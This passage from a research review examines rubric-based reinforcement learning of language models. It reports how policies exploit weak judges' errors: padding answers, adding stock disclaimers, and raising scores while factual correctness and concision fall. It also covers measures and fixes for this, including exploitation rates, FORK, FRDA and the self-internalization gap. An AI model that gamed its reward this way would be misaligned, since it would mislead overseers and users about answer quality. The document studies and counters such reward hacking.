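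Bhattarai and colleagues compared the model trained on example answers only on the held-out rubrics. They did not use it as a control on the outside tests, so the gains on those tests might come from the rubrics or from any extra practice at answering technical questions.

### When the rubric contains the answer

Gunjal and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine and science from Qwen2.5-7B, using about 20,000 prompts for each. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using reference answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

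One of the science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The reference answer is a single sentence in favour of ethanol, and the rubric's first essential criterion is that the response must give the same answer. This rubric therefore partly rewards getting the answer right, much as in mathematics. If exam scores rise after training, the correct answers in the rubrics may explain the gain more than the checklist format does.

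The researchers compared two ways to combine the criteria. The explicit method is the usual weighted sum of separate verdicts. The implicit method gives the judge $f_\phi$ the prompt $x$, the answer $\hat y$ and all the criteria $d_1,\dots,d_k$ together, and asks for one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,\hat y)=f_\phi\big(x,\hat y,\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

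The judge then weights each criterion to suit the answer. This method gave the best results overall and avoids hand-picked weights. But an overall rating can also reflect qualities outside the checklist, so an improvement is harder to attribute to the checklist.

The implicit method's headline gains of 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond are relative improvements over a model trained on ratings from a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Both rubric methods also beat the untrained model, but these percentages don't measure that improvement. The rubric's advantage was much smaller when the comparison model's judge could see the reference answer.

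Another experiment on HealthBench helps separate the two factors. The researchers trained on some of the benchmark's prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the training judge could see | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, made without the reference | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, made from the reference | 35.9% |
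| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric added about eight points when no reference answer was available and about four when one was, so the checklist format itself seems to help. Physicians' rubrics worked no better than machine-written ones, even though the test used criteria written by physicians. The policy had probably learned qualities common to many good medical answers, which fits with internalisation better than memorised criteria would. But the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it shows which reward worked best but not how much training changed any of the models.

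The fixed list of generic criteria, which a policy could learn in full, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the criteria being too general to capture what each question requires. That same generality may make a checklist easy to internalise.

The researchers took more care over format on GPQA. They shuffled the options over ten runs, looked for a boxed letter, and had GPT-4o read the answer if there wasn't one. A correct choice in an unexpected format would still count, but an answer that never settled on an option would not. Training could also have helped the model settle on one, because the instructions for writing rubrics suggest an item requiring "a clear statement 'The final answer is (B)'". The researchers also chose their science prompts to match GPQA Diamond's subject categories, so much of the subject matter is familiar to the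 policy even though the exam is a new kind of task.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two Qwen3 models before and after training on the same science dataset with a weighted-sum reward, in three runs each. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 41.1% to 44.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on example answers instead lowered it to 36.0% and 31.0%, respectively. This is better evidence of transfer than the Llama result because the untrained models already scored far above chance and extra training alone did not help them.

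Training on medical rubrics, by contrast, did not improve accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. The smaller model's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and the larger model's hardly changed (69.0% to 68.9%), although both models improved by five or six points on HealthBench. Hou and colleagues report gains on both MedQA and GPQA with RISE-RL, so medical training can transfer. One possible reason for the difference between science and medicine is that many science rubrics require the correct answer, while clinical rubrics can give most of their points for useful advice.

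### Instructions that state their own criteria

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests whether training on everyday requests carries over to other tasks. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, uses 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct looked at several answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and weighted each resulting checklist item.

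The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model then rated every item from 0 to 100, taking the average of 25 ratings, and short programs helped with exact requirements such as a keyword. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They labelled the answer with the higher weighted score $y^+$ and the other $y^-$, and trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

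$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to departures from that model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one.

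In online reinforcement learning with GRPO, the policy keeps writing new answers and the judge keeps scoring them, so training can reinforce a new habit as soon as it appears. In this DPO experiment, the judge scored all the answers before the first update. If the policy began padding its answers halfway through training, it would get no reward for doing so, even if the judge scored padded answers higher. It would also get no correction for a new fault. DPO also uses only which answer scored higher, not by how much. The results therefore show that checklists can produce good preference data, but they are weaker evidence about what a policy learns when a judge keeps scoring its new answers.

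The researchers ran the same procedure with four other sources of preferences. The table includes two of them: the same judge without a checklist, and Skywork, a reward model that gives each answer a single score. The other two were ArmoRM, which is also a reward model, and the judge's ratings of four general qualities, including helpfulness and honesty.

| Test | Untrained | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
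|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 44.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
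| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |

The paper reports relative gains of 5.4% on FollowBench, 6.9% on InFoBench and 6.4% on Arena-Hard, although its InFoBench scores work out to 7.7%. The same judge without a checklist produced no comparable gains, so the checklist improved the preference data. Skywork did even better than checklist training on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use more ordinary requests, so the improvement on those benchmarks does not require a checklist.

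These tests are all fairly close to the training data. FollowBench and InFoBench give instructions with explicit constraints and check whether the answer meets them, much as the checklists did in training. The largest FollowBench gain was on constraints that narrow the content of an answer, where the score rose from 60.0 to 66.4. The researchers suggest that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole instruction. This habit is useful, but the model can read those criteria in the prompt. Internalising a research or medical checklist would require it to supply criteria that the user left out, which it hasn't had to learn here.

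Programs check IFEval's constraints, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The strict score barely changed, while the loose score, which allows some tidying of the answer before the check, rose by 2.3 points. The researchers warn that small differences on this test are probably noise. *Autorubric* trained its model online, and the model did as well as before or better on eight of IFEval's nine instruction types, with gains of up to 4.5 points. Rubric training therefore seems to carry over to instructions that a program can check, but only by a small amount.

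The results also depended on the starting model. When Qwen2.5-7B had not yet been trained to follow instructions, checklist training raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but training it to imitate WildChat answers raised the score to 55.8. Checklist training barely changed that model's Arena-Hard score, which was 19.6 before training and 19.4 after.

### What the gains can and cannot rule out

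All three experiments provide evidence against memorised criteria as the full explanation, because the test questions were new. For example, knowing that an answer about boric acid should mention ethanol doesn't help a model answer a GPQA question on genetics.

Answer format could still explain the Llama model's GPQA gain. Gunjal and colleagues' scoring rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the scorer fails to recognise a correct choice because of how it is formatted, but their model may still have learned to commit to an option more often. Format is less of a concern for the instruction-following tests, because following a requested format is part of what they measure.

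The effect of length is easier to assess in the checklist experiment, which has adjusted scores. Adjusting for style raised the Arena-Hard gain from 3.3 to 5.6 points, so longer or more elaborate answers do not explain it. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length cut the gain from 2.7 points to 0.9, so length may account for most of it. Bhattarai and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues made no such adjustment to their GPQA scores. A judge's preference for long answers cannot inflate a multiple-choice score, but a model that writes more before choosing may reason more carefully and get more questions right.

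None of these experiments rules out that training only brought out abilities the model already had. With DPO this is almost guaranteed, since the untrained model wrote both answers in every pair. But that is an objection only to the claim that rubric training creates new abilities. If a model could already justify a conclusion carefully and now does so on every first draft, without a reminder, its weights have changed in the way that internalisation requires. Learning only to end answers with "The final answer is (B)" would be a much less interesting change, even if it raised the exam score by the same amount.

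Even when rubric training carries over, the model's ordinary answers may not improve. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the same queries, its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria include, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The trained model wrote about four times as much as before and could place the referral thousands of characters into its answer, but cutting answers by 42% did not restore the score. A single judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on both sets of criteria, and no clinicians took part. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons, although both preferred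 the trained models in writing and dialogue. The effects of the medical training carried over to new patients' questions, but by these measures they made the answers worse.

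## Medical and science answers: training against a weak and a strong judge

Rubric training can raise scores while making answers worse, for two reasons. The judge may give credit for things an answer doesn't contain, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model against a weak judge and a strong one, then had stronger models assess the answers with and without the rubric.

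### Two training judges and three reference judges

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts from RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics. They used 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts for training and held out others for testing. They ran the training four times, once for each combination of subject and training judge, and kept all other settings the same.

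The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied any reward. To choose the training judges, the researchers compared several cheaper models with the majority verdict of these three on the untrained policy's answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its mistakes tended to give too much credit, the kind of error a policy can learn to exploit. In science, about 20% of its verdicts gave credit that the majority refused, while only 4% withheld credit that the majority gave.

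### Measuring undeserved credit

A rising reward can combine real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had only just begun to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and all the judges marked its answers. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

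$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Here $N_k=1$ if criterion $k$ is newly credited, $J_k=1$ if all three reference judges reject it, and the sums run over all test prompts. The invented example below uses one answer to someone starting a blood-pressure tablet.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous and current verdict | Reference judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
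| States when to take the tablet | 5 | unmet, then met | 3 |
| Names two side effects and what to do about each | 4 | unmet, then met | 0 |
| Recommends a blood test after the first weeks | 3 | unmet, then met | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | met, then met | 0 |

The plain-language criterion is excluded because the training judge had already credited it. The other three criteria account for 12 points of new credit, and the reference judges unanimously reject 4 of those points, so the exploitation rate is 33%. If two rejections out of three were enough, the blood test would also count and the rate would be 58%. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the measure conservative.

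With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

These levels do not measure deliberate gaming. A judge that makes random mistakes will mark some criteria as unmet at one checkpoint and met at the next, which counts as new credit even if the policy has learned nothing. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, so that mistakes make up a larger share of new credit. But the weak judge's total reward kept climbing after the reference judges' scores had stalled, which random mistakes would not cause. In the medical run, the reference reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. So even training against the weak judge improved the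 policy by the reference judges' standards, but most of the benefit came early.

The reference judges are models too, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against medical and science experts. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The three reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports calling it the weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored about 80 in both subjects, level with the reference judges. So when it gives credit that the reference judges refuse, there is little reason to assume that the reference judges are right. Some of the 15% to 28% measured under the strong judge may be ordinary disagreement. The experts marked answers that older GPT-4 models gave to other prompts, so the check does not cover the long answers that rubric training produced.

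### Do the curves hold up elsewhere?

Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences could be luck. The results on HealthBench make that less likely. The researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and had GPT-4.1 score the answers against the physicians' rubrics. The untrained model scored 21.4%. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, although their published scores work out to 19%. Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

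The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the same model. Both earned higher scores from the reference judges than the 7-billion-parameter version, but in all three runs the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with Qwen3 models. The training judge was again GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HealthBench-Hard, the reference judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The decline was much steeper in science, where the reference score on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics, fell by about 22 points from its peak. Excessive strictness in the reference judge would explain lower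 scores throughout, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

### Three kinds of judge error

To find out what the training judges had missed, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs. For each, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three groups. The examples here are invented.

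| Error | Share | Criterion | What the credited answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names two side effects and what to do about each | "You may notice nausea or dizziness." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Warns against stopping the tablets suddenly | "Take your tablets every day as prescribed." |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Explains that vitamin C helps the body absorb iron | "Diet affects how well you absorb iron." |

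The judge had explicit instructions to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing, so an unclear rule didn't cause the first kind of error. In every case the policy gets full credit for something easier than the criterion requires. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) also found that GPT-4o-mini often still credited a criterion after they removed the required content from the answer.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the errors fell into the three groups in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limitations of judging by rubric rather than one model's weaknesses. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 had also been one of the judges that rejected the credit, and groups this broad could easily hide differences between the training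 judges.

The results so far suggest that developers should use a better judge. The researchers also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a reference judge. This measure, the self-internalization gap, stopped improving at about the same time as the reference scores. But neither using a better judge nor stopping training at the right time helps if the rubric rewards the wrong thing.

### With the rubric and without it

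The medical run with the strong judge gives the most important result for internalisation. The three reference judges compared the trained model's final answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

In the rubric-free comparison, each judge saw the question and both answers, in both orders, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

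| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges agreed on the direction of the changes in completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

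This result complicates the idea of internalisation. The policy answered without seeing the rubric, and strong judges confirmed that its answers met more of the criteria. If the criteria only require certain content, and the answers contain it, the policy has plausibly internalised much of the rubric. Yet the same judges rated the answers worse. Surface compliance cannot fully explain the lower ratings, because a policy can also become worse by correctly learning an incomplete rubric.

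The result depends partly on the instructions given to the rubric-free judges. They were told to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also rated conciseness just before giving an overall score. These instructions put a policy that has learned to write long answers at a disadvantage, but the lower correctness ratings would matter to a patient whatever the instructions were.

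*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different rubric-free prompt, and its two judges agreed about the medical answers but disagreed about the science ones. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the comparisons with a clear winner, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%. The trained model's science answers were more complete and less focused, and the two judges seem to have weighed those qualities differently. Even without a rubric, each judge favours some qualities over others, so its preferences are not a neutral measure of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against experts only on individual criteria, so nobody knows whether doctors comparing whole answers would have preferred the untrained model's.

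Training with the strong judge reduced the drop in overall rating. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about one point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one, but the model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

### What the rubric pays for

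Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. A presence-based criterion gives credit for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An absence-based criterion gives credit for avoiding a fault, such as a medical error or an invented eligibility rule. Among 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing all the ways an answer might mislead or ramble.

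The trained policy met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria, which carried most of the weight, up from 27.6% before training. The figure for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria that require a specific factual statement, which make up half of the total weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Meeting these criteria takes knowledge of each fact, whereas a policy can attach the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

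Meanwhile, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many absence-based criteria they met. Longer answers also contained more false claims in total.

The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations. They also point to a comparison on HealthBench prompts, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and the reversal was milder. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, and judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. But the model was trained on RubricHub, and the judges without the rubric never saw HealthBench's criteria, so the balance of those criteria cannot explain why these judges were less critical of the trained model. A simpler explanation is that the trained model's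 answers were only 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's on these prompts, compared with nearly three times as long on RubricHub's medical prompts.

### Testing the explanation

If the imbalance in weight causes the problem, changing the reward should reduce it. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same policy, medical data from RubricHub and the rubric-free prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues. The training judge was a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the reference judge was GPT-5.4. Before training, the policy met 22.6% of the rubric by weight, and its answers averaged 2,432 characters.

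| Training reward | Rubric met | Wins against the untrained model, without the rubric | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two added criteria, on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

With the ordinary reward, the reversal was even stronger than in the original experiment. In one answer about a cough, the model signed off as "Qwen" three times and each time carried on with more advice, much of it repeated.

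Giving the absence-based criteria more weight barely helped, so the balance of weights cannot be the whole problem. Adding two criteria that directly required answers to be factually correct and free of padding also did little. Each of the two gives a single verdict on the whole answer, so if every answer in a group contains some padding, they all fail on padding and GRPO has no difference between them to reinforce.

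FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, scores each sentence instead. The judge matches sentences to the criteria they help to satisfy, and each criterion has one unit of credit to divide among its matching sentences. Saying the same thing five times therefore earns each of those sentences a fifth of a unit. Sentences whose total credit falls below a threshold count as unnecessary. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and recall $C$ is the usual weighted share of criteria met. The version in the table combines them as

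$$r_{\text{FORK}}=\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

An extra sentence now lowers the score unless it is correct and adds something new. The result fits Mahmoud and colleagues' broader argument that rubrics reward additions without penalising unwanted material. It gives less support to the idea that absence-based criteria simply need more weight. But FORK rewards necessity and correctness, which are close to the rubric-free judge's criteria, so some improvement by that measure was to be expected. FORK won 84.8% of comparisons with a differently worded judge prompt, so its success does not depend on one exact wording.

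*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the worse answers to how a rubric reward adds up criteria. In a sum, several easy points can make up for missing the one decision that matters, such as telling a patient to go to hospital. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. On the separate set of physicians' criteria, this change recovered about a third of the points the smaller model had lost under the ordinary sum. Asking the judge for one overall rating based on the same checklist recovered nearly 40%. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria recovered nothing.

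These findings are compatible, since in both sets of experiments changing the weights had little effect and changing what an additional item could earn had more. Grouping worked much less well in science, where it recovered about three of the eleven points lost on a different measure of appropriateness. The explanation based on sums therefore probably applies best to checklists that mix essential decisions with many minor items.

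### When parts of the rubric move apart

A rising total score can also hide falling scores on some of the rubric's criteria. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's chat, science and medical prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They sorted the chat criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. As the total reward rose, the score for communication style stayed flat, while scores on its criteria for concise answers fell steadily. They call this intra-rubric reward divergence.

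A dimension's score can rise just because another dimension improves, as when clearer reasoning also makes an answer easier to read. To correct for this, the researchers put the dimensions in a fixed order and removed from each score whatever the earlier dimensions could predict. What remained fell for both communication style and factual reliability. The researchers found that in the answers behind the decline in style, the policy listed irrelevant or repetitive material to satisfy more criteria.

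This can happen because the total reward is a weighted average of the dimension scores. If $r_d$ is the score for dimension $d$ and $W_d$ is the combined weight of its criteria, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_d W_d\,r_d}{\sum_d W_d}$$

A dimension with many heavily weighted criteria can outweigh one with few. The proposed remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), compares the answers in a group separately on each dimension and then averages the results with equal weight:

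$$R_i=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{r_{i,d}-\operatorname{mean}_j(r_{j,d})}{\operatorname{std}_j(r_{j,d})}$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions the prompt's rubric covers, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the answers in the group. A final normalisation turns $R_i$ into the advantage. Suppose content is worth 19 points and brevity 1, and three answers score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on content and 0, 1 and 0.5 on brevity. The ordinary rewards are 0.57, 0.525 and 0.405, so GRPO reinforces the first answer most, even though it scores 0 on brevity. Under FRDA the three values are 0, +0.61 and −0.61, so the second answer is reinforced most.

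The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600, when quality tends to decline. It also includes Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step so that no single shortcut is always rewarded. For each test, the table shows the better result of the two rates.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary rubric reward | Rubric Dropout | FRDA |
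|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

FRDA did best on every test, though it nearly tied with Rubric Dropout on HealthBench. Xia and colleagues note that the medical rubrics were the most evenly balanced, which left less for FRDA to correct. Even the policy trained with the ordinary reward outscored the untrained model on all four tests, including Arena-Hard, where judges compare answers without a rubric. So divergence inside a rubric does not always make the answers worse overall, and the reversal in medicine may not extend to everyday chat.

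FRDA slowed the loss of concision but did not stop it. At step 600, the model trained with FRDA gave chat answers 13% shorter than the one trained with the ordinary reward, but both models' answers had grown by more than a third since step 400. A drawback of equal weighting is that it gives a minor matter of style as much weight as factual reliability whenever a rubric covers both.

Rebalancing also can't help with a quality that the rubric never mentions. To cover such qualities, Xia and colleagues added a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers, and counted only the part of its score that the rubric dimensions could not predict. In chat, this raised the late Arena-Hard average to 79.6. The preference model alone reached 77.1, nearly ten points more than the ordinary rubric reward, so on this test the rubric contributed much less than the general preferences it was supposed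 to spell out.

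## Comparing the model with and without the rubric in its prompt

Most of the evidence so far depends on a judge, and a policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap needs no judge because it uses only the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. If training has made the criteria part of how the policy normally writes, the gap should shrink.

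### Scoring the same answer twice

The researchers took the measurement at checkpoints throughout training, using 300 test prompts. For each test prompt, they put the rubric in the system prompt, a message that comes before the user's, and had the policy write ten answers, telling it to follow the criteria closely without mentioning them. They then ran each answer through the policy twice, once with the rubric and once with only the user's message, to compute the probability of each token in the answer.

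For an answer $o$ to prompt $x$ with rubric $C$, the average log-probabilities per token are

$$\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{n}\log\pi_\theta(o_n\mid x,C,o_{<n}),\qquad \ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{n}\log\pi_\theta(o_n\mid x,o_{<n})$$

The gap at training step $t$ is the average difference over all 3,000 answers:

$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{300\cdot 10}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\Big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}\big(o_{i,j}^{(t)}\big)-\ell^{\text{cond}}\big(o_{i,j}^{(t)}\big)\Big]$$

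The result is normally negative because the policy generated the answers with the rubric in its prompt. As the gap closes, the result rises towards zero.

Suppose someone is starting blood-pressure tablets and the rubric asks for a warning about dizziness. With the rubric in its prompt, the model writes "Stand up slowly at first".

| Token | With the rubric | Without it | Difference in log-probability |
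|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| up | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| slowly | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| first | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average | | | −0.54 |

Most of the difference comes from the first word, which sets the answer's subject. After that, the rubric has little effect on how the policy finishes the sentence. If training raised the prompt-only probabilities of "Stand", "slowly" and "at" to 0.20, 0.80 and 0.45, the average would be −0.18, and the gap would be two thirds smaller.

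With its sign reversed, the gap estimates a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts text drawn from another. Here it is how much worse the policy predicts its own rubric-in-prompt answers when it can't see the rubric. The divergence is zero only if the rubric makes no difference to any probability. (The match is approximate, because the formula divides each answer by its own length.)

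The gap is insensitive to some faults because this direction of KL divergence is measured only on answers written with the rubric in the prompt. For example, a policy might write exactly as it would with the rubric, except that 30% of its prompt-only answers open with an irrelevant paragraph. The measured answers never contain that paragraph. The fault only lowers the probability of their first token by 30%, which changes that token's log probability by −0.36 and the average over a 500-token answer by less than 0.001.

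### A signal for when to stop

In all four training runs, the gap correlated strongly with the reference judges' reward across checkpoints (0.91 to 0.97). With the strong training judge, the gap narrowed until the end of training, but with the weak one it narrowed only until the middle, then levelled off or widened. The training judge's reward didn't help in deciding when to stop, because it peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run.

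The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. Mahmoud and colleagues also published the reference scores of the rubric-in-prompt answers at ten checkpoints of each weak-judge run. Those scores don't measure internalisation, yet they correlate with the prompt-only scores at 0.98 in medicine and 0.90 in science. The turning point is better evidence, because a measure that only rose with training would not have shown it.

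The researchers tested how well they could find that point from the gap, using policies of three sizes, all trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

| Policy | Step where the gap is closest to zero | Step where reference reward peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

Stopping regret is the reference reward lost by choosing one checkpoint instead of the best one. Choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13 points out of 100, while choosing by the training judge's reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81. The HealthBench scores of the 7-billion-parameter policy are consistent with this result, since they were still within 0.2 points of their peak at step 250, where the gap was smallest.

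The exact matches are probably partly luck. The published reference scores for the smallest policy are practically the same at steps 250 and 350, so its peak is broad, and a stopping rule could choose a step far from the best one with little loss in score. The benefit of early stopping is also modest, at under two points, compared with the roughly 13 points that training had added to the reference reward. Early stopping would matter more in runs like those of Yang and colleagues, where the reference score in science fell much further, but they did not measure the gap.

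Measuring the gap is cheaper than sending every answer to three frontier models, but it still requires a rubric for each test prompt and access to the policy's probabilities. The researchers located the smallest gap after the runs had finished, so they showed only that it can be used to pick a good checkpoint from a completed run. A developer who wanted to use it to decide when to stop training would have to choose how long the gap must widen before treating the change as a real reversal.

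### What else could close the gap?

Training changes the policy's outputs both with and without the rubric in the prompt, so the gap between them could shrink even if the policy has not internalised the rubric. In the invented example, the probability of "Stand" without the rubric might stay at 0.05 while the probability with it falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The log-probability difference for that token would then shrink from −2.08 to −0.69, only because the policy had become worse at following the rubric.

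To check for this, the researchers had the reference judges score answers the model wrote with the rubric in its prompt throughout the two weak-judge runs. The table shows four of the ten checkpoints.

| Step | Medicine, with rubric | Medicine, prompt only | Science, with rubric | Science, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
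| 450 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Answers written with the rubric in the prompt got slightly better, so a loss of rubric-following ability doesn't explain the smaller gap. The researchers did not repeat the check for the strong judge, where they considered the risk lower. But the answers could have changed even if their score stayed steady. Yang and colleagues found that their policy's answers had become less varied and more like templates late in ordinary rubric training. If a policy uses the same template with and without the rubric, the two versions match on more tokens whatever the template contains.

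Longer answers could also narrow the gap, but length seems unlikely to be the main cause. If the policy learns to write long answers full of predictable headings and stock phrases, those tokens will be likely under either prompt and will pull the average towards zero. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that answers grew most under the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 times under the strong judge. If length were the main cause, the gap should have closed most steadily in the weak-judge runs, but it stalled in those runs.

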